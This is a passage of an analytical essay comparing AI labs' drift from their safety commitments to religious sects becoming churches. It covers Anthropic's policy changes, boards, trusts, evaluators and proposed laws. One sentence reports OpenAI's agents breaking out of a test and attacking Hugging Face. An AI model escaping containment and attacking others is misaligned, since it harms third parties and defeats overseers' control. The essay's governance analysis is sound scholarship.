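| Gift of 5 percent of stock | Amodei | Control by people who are not investors | Little, unless the fund gains a say in the company |

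Calvin's strongest evidence is version 3 of the RSP, and Amodei's is the refused sales and the delayed model. The two are compatible, because Anthropic can give up revenue now while refusing to promise that it will do so later. This combination is odd for a group that is supposedly drifting from sect to church, because sects that relax usually keep strict rules on paper long after they stop enforcing them.

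Both lists are also incomplete. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations partly forced Anthropic to make several of the choices Amodei is proud of, in ways the public can't see. Calvin's quotation about second place is only a remark, and on its own deserves no more weight than one of Amodei's essays.

### The leaked draft bill

The draft bill is the most complicated item on Calvin's list. Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices before someone leaked it to the press in October. The bill would let the Commerce Department use an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards.

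In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that a court process would be too slow for irreversible mistakes, and that the lab would probably choose the evaluator the government relied on. He also thought the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the company wanted Congress to override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. He agreed that the draft could be better and promised to protect the states' role more clearly.

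Six weeks later Amodei moved closer to the critics' position. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also wanted companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

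Neither the draft nor the essay is good evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because neither bound the company. The draft does show that Anthropic was willing to start from a weaker position in private than it later took in public. A new bill from the company with the stronger terms would show whether its position has really changed.

### How far rivals and the government moved

The rest of the industry has also changed a lot since 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Much of the gap between Anthropic and other developers closed because the other developers changed.

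Version 3 then brought Anthropic's commitments even closer to those of other companies. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. If they do, Anthropic could look as distinctive as before while the whole industry promises less.

Anthropic sometimes looks stricter because a rival has changed its position, even though Anthropic's own has stayed the same. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was dropping its support for limits on chip exports while Anthropic continued to support them. Anthropic's support for these limits, an item on Amodei's list, is weak evidence of sacrifice because the limits also hold back its Chinese competitors.

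In the autumn of 2026, rivals and the government moved toward Anthropic's position, at least in words. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman in agreeing with Amodei's September essay. Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then called for steps across the industry similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already accepted. If other labs take these steps, the gap between them and Anthropic on outside access will shrink without any drift by Anthropic. Anthropic's example may have helped, but so may public alarm over Coxon's resignation and over OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

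Rivals' actions are less encouraging than their words. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models. Amodei wants the law to limit how fast that kind of work can proceed.

The government hasn't been consistent either. The administration behind the accord had spent much of the year trying to make Anthropic drop its last limits on military use, and had blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model in what Mowshowitz calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion". Anthropic's distance from the government therefore depends on the issue.

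### The three labs on the five indicators

In the table below, a 0 means the lab was much like an ordinary AI company, and a 1 means it had made a promise or created a safeguard with large gaps. A 2 means it had given something up to act on its difference from ordinary AI companies, or had built that difference firmly into its structure. The scores are rough judgments, and a dash means there is no later document to support one.

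| Lab and indicator | Early position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Readiness to stop | 1: would help a safer rival near AGI (2018 charter) | 1: safeguards required, but adjustable if rivals lack them (2025 framework) |
| Position relative to the frontier | 0: must be at the cutting edge (2018 charter) | 0: within months of its rivals (Amodei's November 2026 essay) |
| Outside examiners | 1: researchers encouraged to publish (2015 announcement) | 1: the evaluator METR tested GPT-5, but OpenAI had to approve its report (METR's 2025 report) |
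| Control by non-investors | 2: non-profit with no shareholders (2015 announcement) | 1: non-profit appoints directors, with largely the same people on both boards (2025 restructuring) |
| Revenue given up | 2: no need to earn a return (2015 announcement) | 0: no cap on investors' returns (2025 restructuring) |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Readiness to stop | 1: would pause if safeguards fell behind (2023 RSP) | 1: no general commitment, but a real delay (2026 RSP and November essay) |
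| Position relative to the frontier | 1: did not want to speed up progress (2023 *Core Views*) | 0: strategy works best from the lead (November 2026 essay) |
| Outside examiners | 1: METR's predecessor tested an early Claude (its 2023 report) | 2: evaluators with nearly the access of employees (November 2026 essay) |
| Control by non-investors | 1: trust would gradually gain the right to elect most directors (2023 announcement) | 1: trust elects most directors, but founders and staff may overrule it (2026 stock-market filing) |
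| Revenue given up | 2: held back the first Claude (2023 *Core Views*) | 2: delayed Mythos and refused some sales (Amodei's October 2026 reply) |
| **Safe Superintelligence** | | |
| Readiness to stop | 1: safety would stay ahead of capabilities (2024 announcement) | – |
| Position relative to the frontier | 0: would advance as fast as possible (2024 announcement) | – |
| Outside examiners | 0: no provision for them (2024 announcement) | – |
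| Control by non-investors | 0: no outside body with power over the company (2024 announcement) | – |
| Revenue given up | 2: nothing to sell before superintelligence (2024 announcement) | 2: still the default plan, though it might change (2025 interview) |

OpenAI moved furthest on control and revenue, the two indicators most closely tied to its need for capital. This fits the argument that dependence on outsiders makes a group conform. Anthropic needed capital just as much, but it moved closer to the industry only in its position relative to the frontier, and moved further from the industry on outside examiners.

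Anthropic's score for readiness to stop is the same for 2023 and 2026, even though this is where its record changed most. In 2023 it had a written duty to pause but had never acted on it, whereas in 2026 it has a delay in effect but no general duty to continue it. The 2026 score should rise to 2 if Anthropic extends the delay in January because its safeguards aren't ready, or if it keeps new models off the market while rivals take its customers.

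## What slows or reverses the drift

A lab doesn't have to keep drifting once it has started. Some religious groups have kept demanding practices for centuries, and a few that relaxed theirs later became stricter again. Their methods may not all work in a company, but labs have also created some of their own ways to slow the drift.

### Separation from the surroundings

The Amish are the best-known established sect. They don't own cars, they speak a German dialect among themselves, and their children leave school after the eighth grade, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. An Amish teenager therefore grows up with few outside friends and few qualifications for outside jobs. The Amish decide as adults whether to be baptized, and the large majority choose to be, so they are still a sect by Weber's test after three centuries.

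J. Milton Yinger, who coined the term "established sect", argued that whether a group remains a sect depends on what it objects to. Methodists cared most about personal sin, and society has little reason to mind people who drink less and work harder. Quakers refused to fight or swear oaths, which kept them in conflict with governments however rich they became. If Yinger is right, a lab that objects to how the whole industry behaves should resist the drift longer than one that only wants its own models to be safe.

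Bryan Wilson looked instead at how sects control their contact with outsiders. Some isolate themselves by settling somewhere remote or keeping their own language. Others live among outsiders but insulate themselves with rules, such as distinctive dress or a ban on marrying nonmembers, and the Amish use both methods.

There is some evidence that contact lowers tension even when most members are converts. *Broadening the Boundaries of Church-Sect Theory* (Lawson, 1998) describes how Adventist missionaries in developing countries built schools and clinics and joined councils with other missions. A century later, most members there were still first-generation converts, who by Niebuhr's reasoning should be strict. Lawson found them far less sectarian than American Adventists had been when a similar share of them were converts. His finding is more a well-informed judgment than a measurement, based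 on more than 3,000 interviews in 55 countries.

Safe Superintelligence is the most isolated of the three labs. It sells nothing and publishes little, so customers and reviewers have few ways to influence it. But unlike an Amish farm, which can come close to supporting itself, a frontier lab needs investors or customers to pay for its computing power.

Insulation is more realistic for a company like Anthropic. It could, for example, keep large shareholders out of decisions about whether a model is ready for release. That rule would exclude the founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of them owns about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4 percent of the company.

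### Recruits from outside the mainstream

A group can also stay strict by taking in people who haven't yet adapted to the society around it. In *When Immigrants Take Over*, Lawson studied this among Adventists in New York. At the end of 1944, the region had about 4,500 Adventists, nearly all of them white or African American. By 1996 it had about 34,500, and almost 90 percent were immigrants or young members of immigrant families, mostly from the Caribbean and Latin America.

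The immigrants were stricter than the Americans they joined. In a survey of 3,306 Hispanic Adventists across North America, 95 percent said they attended church at least weekly, but that figure is too high because the researchers handed out the survey at church services. Expulsions are better evidence of strictness. In the first three months of 1996, Hispanic congregations in one of the two New York conferences baptized 149 people and expelled 110. The conference's other congregations baptized 114 and expelled nine.

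But the immigrants' children soon became more like other Americans. Their parents wanted them to have a good education, which often led to careers outside the community. Many families in one Haitian congregation even chose Catholic schools, although their religion taught them to expect persecution from Catholics. Korean members told Lawson that their young people largely disappeared from the New York church once they left for college. Puerto Rican and Cuban congregations, whose members had generally been in the country longer, cared less about the traditional rules than Dominican and Colombian ones. These groups may have already differed when they arrived, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. Lawson concluded that immigration had slowed Adventism's drift only temporarily and only where immigrants were concentrated.

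An invented example shows why the effect fades. A group has 100 members whose strictness averages 5 out of 10. Fifty newcomers arrive at 9, which raises the average to 6.3. If the newcomers then lose half their extra strictness each period, the average falls to 5.7 after one period and 5.3 after two. To get back to 6.3 after the first period, the group would need 38 more newcomers at 9.

Stricter members can still affect decisions while there are enough of them. In 1995 the North American Adventist church asked the world church for permission to ordain women as ministers in its region. Delegates refused by more than two to one, with strong opposition from the developing world. Lawson thinks their votes reflected male-dominated cultures more than sectarian theology. Whatever the delegates' reasons, the North American church could not relax the rule on its own.

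A lab could try to hire more people from universities, independent evaluators and other places where concern about AI risk is common. Anthropic started this way, but it is now growing so fast that it would need a very large number of such people. Some people have also left for these places, as Joe Benton did when he went to METR. Lawson observed that second-generation Hispanics who became teachers or social workers often grew less sectarian, while those in technical fields were more likely to stay traditional. Researchers may similarly keep a lab's founding outlook longer than colleagues who spend their days with customers and officials.

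### Enough tension, but not too much

Strictness can help a group grow by keeping out free riders, but a group that is too strict provokes hostility and puts off recruits. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, therefore proposed that new religious movements do best at a medium level of tension, one of ten conditions for success that he applied to the Mormons.

By this account, the Mormons reduced their tension with the surrounding society whenever it became dangerous. After they stopped allowing new plural marriages in 1890, President Benjamin Harrison granted existing polygamists an amnesty. In 1978 the church opened its priesthood to men of all races, though Stark thinks the pressure for that change came mostly from its own members.

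The membership figures that he gives fit the idea fairly well:

| Period | Growth in Mormon membership |
|---|---|
| 1880–1885 | 23 percent |
| 1885–1890, during federal prosecutions | 15 percent |
| 1890–1895, after the ban on new plural marriages | 23 percent |
| 1895–1900 | 23 percent |

One dip is weak evidence, however, and Stark's survey data don't add much. He compared 239 Mormons who attended church every week with 191 who attended less often. Of the weekly attenders, 91 percent identified strongly with their church and none smoked. Among the others, 25 percent identified strongly and a third smoked. Stark uses the comparison to show how strictness benefits a congregation. But weekly attenders are probably more committed in other ways too, whatever their church demands.

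The proposition is also hard to test because "medium" has no independent definition, so it is easy to decide after a group succeeds that its tension was about right. Jehovah's Witnesses are usually thought stricter than Mormons, yet in Europe they outnumber Mormons by 3.4 to 1. Stark explains this with another of his conditions, which is that people prefer a new religion that lets them keep more of the one they know.

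If medium tension does help a group succeed, a lab has a selfish reason not to drift too far. Anthropic's reputation for caution attracts recruits and some customers, an advantage it would lose by becoming just like its competitors. In its dispute with the Department of Defense, it gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which looks like an attempt to stay at medium tension. But what counts as medium changes with the surroundings, so a lab aiming for it could still become less careful along with its rivals.

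### Groups that became stricter again

Stark believes that the Mormons softened many of their positions but kept roughly the same overall tension with society. He cites the sociologist Armand Mauss, whose book *The Angel and the Beehive* (1994) describes how the church grew more like the society around it in the first half of the twentieth century. From about the 1960s, church leaders deliberately reversed course, which Mauss called retrenchment. They put more emphasis on obedience to the living prophet, missionary work, temple rites and religious classes for the young. Mauss thought they did this because Mormons had become so respectable that they risked losing their separate identity.

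Mormon leaders were well placed to do this. They serve for life, ordinary members don't elect them, and members believe God speaks through the church's president. Few churches have such a strong central authority. A company whose founders control most of the votes comes close.

Methodism had drifted much further toward the church end. Niebuhr assumed that groups could move only in that direction. In *The new holy clubs*, Finke and Stark (2001) used data from Methodist congregations to test a newer theory, in which some groups move back toward the sect end. Under this theory, groups are most likely to become stricter when they are market-dependent, meaning that they must attract their own support instead of relying on the state. The most committed members usually give the most, so a congregation that needs their money has a reason to offer the stricter religion they want.

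A study of congregations can't show that a whole denomination has changed direction, because the strict congregations may leave it. Between 2019 and 2023, about a quarter of United Methodist congregations in the United States left the church. Most were conservative and objected that the church wasn't enforcing its bans on same-sex weddings and gay clergy. In 2024, with many of its strictest members gone, the church repealed both bans.

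Labs also depend on a market, but their money comes from customers and investors, few of whom will pay more for caution. The people who most want a strict lab are often its employees, who draw salaries from the lab rather than fund it. A return to strictness therefore has to come from staff, from recruits with other offers, or from the lab's leaders. Anthropic's delay is the closest any of the three labs has come to retrenchment, and the company's chief executive announced it.

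### Strict orders inside a lenient church

Strict believers can sometimes stay in a more lenient church. Medieval monks and friars took vows of poverty, chastity and obedience inside a church that asked far less of everyone else. The sociologists Roger Finke and Patricia Wittberg argued in 2000 that new religious orders gave the Catholic Church the kind of revival that Protestants got from new sects, but without a schism.

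Religious orders drifted despite their independence. Many owned land, chose their own superiors, trained their own recruits and answered to the pope instead of the local bishop. In 1098 a group of Benedictine monks founded a new monastery at Cîteaux to keep their order's rule more strictly, but within two centuries their successors, the Cistercians, had grown rich as well. The orders' independence also had limits. Pope John XXII condemned the strictest wing of the Franciscans, who insisted on complete poverty, and four of them were burned at the stake in Marseille in 1318.

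A safety team inside a lab has much less protection than a religious order. Executives set its budget, choose its leader and can close it. OpenAI didn't give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and the team had no way to make it do so. A safety team would be more like a religious order if it had a guaranteed budget, a leader the chief executive couldn't dismiss, and the right to publish without permission. None of the three labs appears to have a team with all of these.

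Even a well-protected safety team could make the rest of the company less careful. Troeltsch pointed out that the medieval church held monks to a higher standard than everybody else. Ordinary Catholics could admire strictness without practicing it. Engineers who know that a safety team exists may likewise feel that safety is somebody else's job.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, with their purposes written into their legal structure. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

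Public benefit corporation status mainly gives directors more freedom. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors couldn't have refused Elon Musk's offer because it was so high, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

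Directors who want to put profit first have nearly as much freedom as those who want to put the mission first. Delaware law lets only stockholders, not the public that is supposed to benefit, sue over how a company balances profit against its mission. Courts will generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. Benefit to humanity is also much harder to measure than profit. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the missions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three promise to benefit humanity, even though Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary corporation.

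The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, offer little guidance because they are far smaller than the two labs. Neither lab seems to have made a different decision because it is a public benefit corporation.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

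Anthropic's trust is a more ambitious check on drift, because it chooses most of the company's board. It began with five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic has said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

The trust had four trustees in October 2026. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None of the four made their name in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

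*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trust's fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but trustees will find it harder to seem independent of a company that might later employ them.

The trust has also lacked a secure majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board's seven seats as of early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares had elected one more director. The trust could fill the other four seats, but one had been empty since May, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could normally break a tie, so for more than four months the trust's directors could have lost a vote even if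 they all agreed.

Sources differ on the trust's other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the stock-market filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both could be true if the trust acts through its directors. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This would give those directors time to object.

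Anthropic's stockholders have been able to override its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't check how large a majority it required.

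### What the stock listing changed

Going public changed who could use that override. Anthropic now has five kinds of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1 percent on general matters |
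| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they can't remove the trust by themselves. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can still remove it together, the main threat to the trust has shifted from outside investors to people inside the company. This makes the trust safer if insiders care more about the mission than investors do. But many employees now own valuable shares, and most joined recently.

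Investors could still gain power if the founders fell out. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. This is plausible, since Anthropic itself began with a quarrel among the leaders of OpenAI.

The founders' share disappears if the number of founders at the company, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust would then choose most of the directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. The trust could therefore become most powerful after the people who designed it have gone, which is when Niebuhr would expect the company to need it most.

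So far the trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. There is no public record of it stopping a release or reversing a decision. It may have influenced some decisions in private, since executives might not propose anything they expect its directors to reject.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's directors used their strongest power when they dismissed Sam Altman, but a staff revolt brought him back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A staff revolt could also defeat Anthropic's trust, because it can replace directors but not several thousand employees.

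In October 2025 OpenAI made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that protect the safety role of the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed non-profit that appoints the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions. The committee has some independence because its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though it hasn't publicly halted a release.

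OpenAI decided to leave its non-profit in control after talks with the attorneys general. This is probably the clearest case of a brake on the drift changing a major decision at any of the three labs. The attorneys general could go to court to protect a charity's assets, and they didn't depend on OpenAI for money or jobs. Altman's supporters had threatened the board with mass resignations, but they had no similar leverage over a state.

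Even this protection may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement if its structure got in the way of going public at a good price.

### Evaluators inside the company

The Cistercians tried to prevent drift through inspections. Every year the abbot of a founding monastery visited its daughter houses to check that the monks were keeping the rule. Amodei says Anthropic has begun a somewhat similar arrangement with embedded evaluators, outside examiners it agreed in September to admit.

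Evaluators impose little burden on a lab and can't stop a release, which may be why Anthropic accepted them more readily than delays. But they can provide information. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Nobody outside can tell how close the company is to believing this, and its leaders have strong reasons not to believe it. Evaluators who saw the same test results could reach their own conclusion and tell the public or the government.

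Evaluators can slow the drift only if they can publish bad news and keep their access afterwards. An evaluator whose access the lab can end has a reason to soften criticism. One who spends years among the lab's staff may also come to share their assumptions. The Cistercian order's inspectors were themselves Cistercians, and they did not keep the order from growing rich. Anthropic's arrangement with evaluators is too new to judge, and no evaluator is yet known to have changed a decision there.

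### A law that binds every competitor

If any of these brakes makes a lab more careful than its rivals, it also puts that lab at a competitive disadvantage. A law that applies to every competitor removes this disadvantage.

In this invented example, two labs each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. The numbers measure how good the outcome is for one lab, counting both its profits and its concern about safety.

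| This lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 2 |
| Hurry, with no law | 9 | 5 |
| Hurry, with a penalty of 4 | 5 | 1 |

Without a law, a lab does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. It gets 9 rather than 7 if the rival is careful, and 5 rather than 2 if the rival hurries. Both labs therefore hurry and get 5, although each would get 7 if both were careful. The penalty makes being careful the better choice in both cases, without either lab having to become more idealistic or trust the other. Unlike most brakes that rely on members, the law also works on a lab whose staff have lost their founders' convictions.

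The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty must be 16 to have the same average effect as a penalty of 4 imposed every time. Embedded evaluators would be much more useful under such a law, because their reports could lead to a penalty and not just embarrassment.

The laws that once closed American shops on Sundays are a fairly close parallel from religion. A Christian shopkeeper who wanted to close for church didn't lose customers to a less devout competitor, because the competitor had to close too. In a 2008 paper, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman reported that church attendance and donations fell when states repealed these laws. Shops and churches were competing for people's time, so the laws had protected churches as well as shopkeepers.

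The same laws burdened people who kept a different Sabbath. Lawson mentions Adventist farmers who faced arrest for working on Sundays after resting on Saturdays. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's law against a challenge by Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers, who had to close on both days to keep their Sabbath. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still burden some people much more than others. If lawmakers copied one lab's safety practices, that lab would have little to change, while a rival with different but equally good methods might have to replace them.

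A law that applied to every lab would also make strictness less useful as a signal. If every lab has to wait before using a new model for research, waiting no longer shows recruits which lab cares most about safety. A lab that supports such a law gives up some of what sets it apart.

Amodei has proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The last two would do the most to keep cautious companies from falling behind, because they would directly limit how fast companies develop AI. California's existing law leaves companies to write their own safety frameworks, so a company can still respond to competition by publishing a weaker one.

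No American law can bind a developer in China. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Until there is an agreement with China, an American law can remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious only among the labs it covers. The further ahead those labs are of everyone else, the more the law can slow them down before they face that disadvantage again.

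## Where the comparison fails

Measures against drift work only if they address its cause, so if labs change for different reasons than sects do, the history of religion is a poor guide to stopping drift in labs. There are good reasons to doubt the comparison, and several other theories explain the same events without it.

### Who benefits from strictness

Iannaccone's theory of strict churches assumes that members enjoy what their group produces, but a lab's caution mostly benefits people who don't work there. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its cybersecurity model Mythos for four months. The delay mainly protected people whose software might have been attacked using Mythos. If a safety measure protects everyone in the world equally, Anthropic's 5,300 employees together get less than a millionth of the benefit.

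The people who do benefit also have little power over the lab. Unhappy churchgoers can stop attending and giving money. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to benefit humanity, but the public can't sue to enforce its terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, notes that only the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can. They might sue trustees who harmed the company, but they probably wouldn't sue over an unsafe decision that was profitable.

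The best reply is that people can value what their group does for others. An employee who wants AI to go well gains something from careful colleagues, much as a volunteer at a charity gains from colleagues who work hard. So Iannaccone's theory can still apply, but only to employees who already share the founders' concern.

### Tension is not a measure of safety

Tension measures how far a lab is from its surroundings, and the surroundings can be careful or careless:

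| | Careful industry | Careless industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lab resembles the industry | Low tension, careful lab | Low tension, careless lab |
| Lab does the opposite | High tension, careless lab | High tension, careful lab |

A company that left a careful industry in order to move faster would be a sect in the technical sense. The definition of drift can also give strange results. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to adopt. Matching such a safeguard would make Anthropic safer, but it would also count as drift because it would move the company toward its surroundings.

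Sociologists never meant tension as a measure of merit, so this objection applies more to careless uses of the theory than to the theory itself. The theory describes whether a group keeps its distinctive demands, not whether those demands were good.

Anthropic has moved from an absolute standard of safety toward comparing itself with its rivals. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI, so a rival's dangerous model could not excuse its own. Under version 3, it can argue that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

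### Learning or drift

A lab's rules depend on claims about what AI systems can do, and some of those claims will turn out to be wrong. If a lab drops a safety test after learning that the test doesn't work, it hasn't necessarily accommodated the society around it, as a sect does when it becomes a church.

Some writers doubt that beliefs about AI differ so much from religious ones. Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of law and religion, argues in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* that the beliefs of effective altruists and related groups are religious by American legal standards. He uses a judge's test from 1979, based on whether a belief system addresses fundamental questions, gives comprehensive answers and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. May admits that the outward signs are the hardest part to meet, though he points to pledges to give away a tenth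 of one's income. He also compares a forecaster's claim that AI would transform the world by 2027 or 2028 with the evangelist Billy Graham's prediction in 1951 that the world would end within two years.

Beliefs can pass a legal test for religion and still be open to evidence. Both of May's examples have dates, so anyone can check them. The important difference is how believers respond when the date passes. Wilson explains that after Christ failed to return in 1844, the people who became Seventh-day Adventists decided that the prophecy referred to an event in heaven, which nobody could check. Jehovah's Witnesses likewise hold that God's kingdom was established in 1914 but would become visible only later. A lab could similarly redefine a danger threshold each time a model came close to it.

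Three questions can help outsiders tell learning from drift:

| Question | If the lab is learning | If the lab is drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Did it say beforehand what would make it change? | Yes, and that condition has occurred | No, or it changed before the condition occurred |
| Did new evidence come first? | Yes, and the evidence was about the danger | The main news was that the rule had become costly |
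| Do its changes go both ways? | Some rules get stricter and others looser | Costly rules nearly always get looser |

Changes in one direction become more suspicious as they accumulate. If honest learning were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, six changes would all loosen it only once in 64 times. But the evidence can point one way for a while, so a run like this justifies a closer look but doesn't prove drift.

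### Testing the end of the pause commitment

Version 3 of the RSP, which removed Anthropic's general commitment to pause, is a good change to test because the company published its reasons.

Anthropic had stated a condition in advance, the October 2024 exception for careless rivals. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic said it would invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the American government if it used this exception. But by its own account, Anthropic dropped the commitment before the condition was met. It wrote at the time that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Many people hadn't understood that the commitment had this condition. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that they might revise the policy as they learned more, but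 never that it depended on what other companies did.

New evidence did come first, but little of it was about the danger. In its announcement, Anthropic said that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

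Anthropic had learned more about how hard it is to measure risk, which is a reason to rewrite the thresholds but hardly a reason to expect less danger. Its other evidence was about how hard the promise was to keep. The federal government had done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single company. Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that this was likely. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition". The leaders of a strict church learn something similar when they notice that a rule is driving members away.

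Overall, Anthropic has mostly tightened its rules about what to disclose but loosened its rules about when to stop. Version 3 added regular risk reports and public safety goals. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards against biological weapons, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met it almost three months early. The changelog for version 3.4, from July 2026, both tightens and loosens the disclosure rules. Anthropic must now disclose when it removes material from a public risk report, but it can limit the complete version to 200 employees instead of sharing it with all staff who have regular clearance.

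These answers make the end of the pause commitment look more like adaptation to competition than learning about danger. Anthropic's later turn toward caution looks somewhat more like learning. The first reason Amodei gave in his September essay was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, which is evidence about the danger. But Anthropic hadn't said beforehand what rate of progress would be too fast.

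A later event supports Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that it had reached a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its November announcement about the AI research threshold on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. A document from the day before said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Anthropic was therefore willing to make the admission early, based on a forecast. But the consequences are now much lighter, so this doesn't show that it would have accepted the old consequences.

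### Employees are not a congregation

Employees turn over much faster than churchgoers. If 15 percent of a lab's staff left each year, half of its current staff would be gone in a little over four years.

A theory that allows a "generation" to last anywhere from nine months to 30 years can fit almost any sequence of events. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by defining where each generation begins before they look at the results. For example, they could treat everyone who joined a lab after it released its first commercial product as its second generation.

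Hiring also makes changes in membership easier to reverse, since a lab can look for different recruits next month. A chief executive can change a lab's direction in a day because employees have to carry out decisions they disagree with, whereas a denomination may need years of debate and a vote at its governing conference.

Employees can have more influence than churchgoers because they can leave easily, as OpenAI's staff revolt of 2023 showed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls OpenAI's staff an irreplaceable labor force. Few congregations could threaten their bishop with a comparable loss. The views of a lab's staff can therefore matter a great deal, at least in a crisis, even though the staff are not members in the religious sense.

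### What three cases can show

Suppose all three labs had clearly drifted. If labs of this kind drift independently, each with probability p, the chance that all three drift is p³. That chance is below 5 percent only if p is below the cube root of 0.05, or about 0.37, which is the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on p. Three drifting labs out of three would therefore be compatible with a world in which most labs founded over safety never drift.

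More cases would help, but only slowly:

| Independent labs, all of which drifted | Lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 3 | 37 percent |
| 10 | 74 percent |
| 29 | 90 percent |

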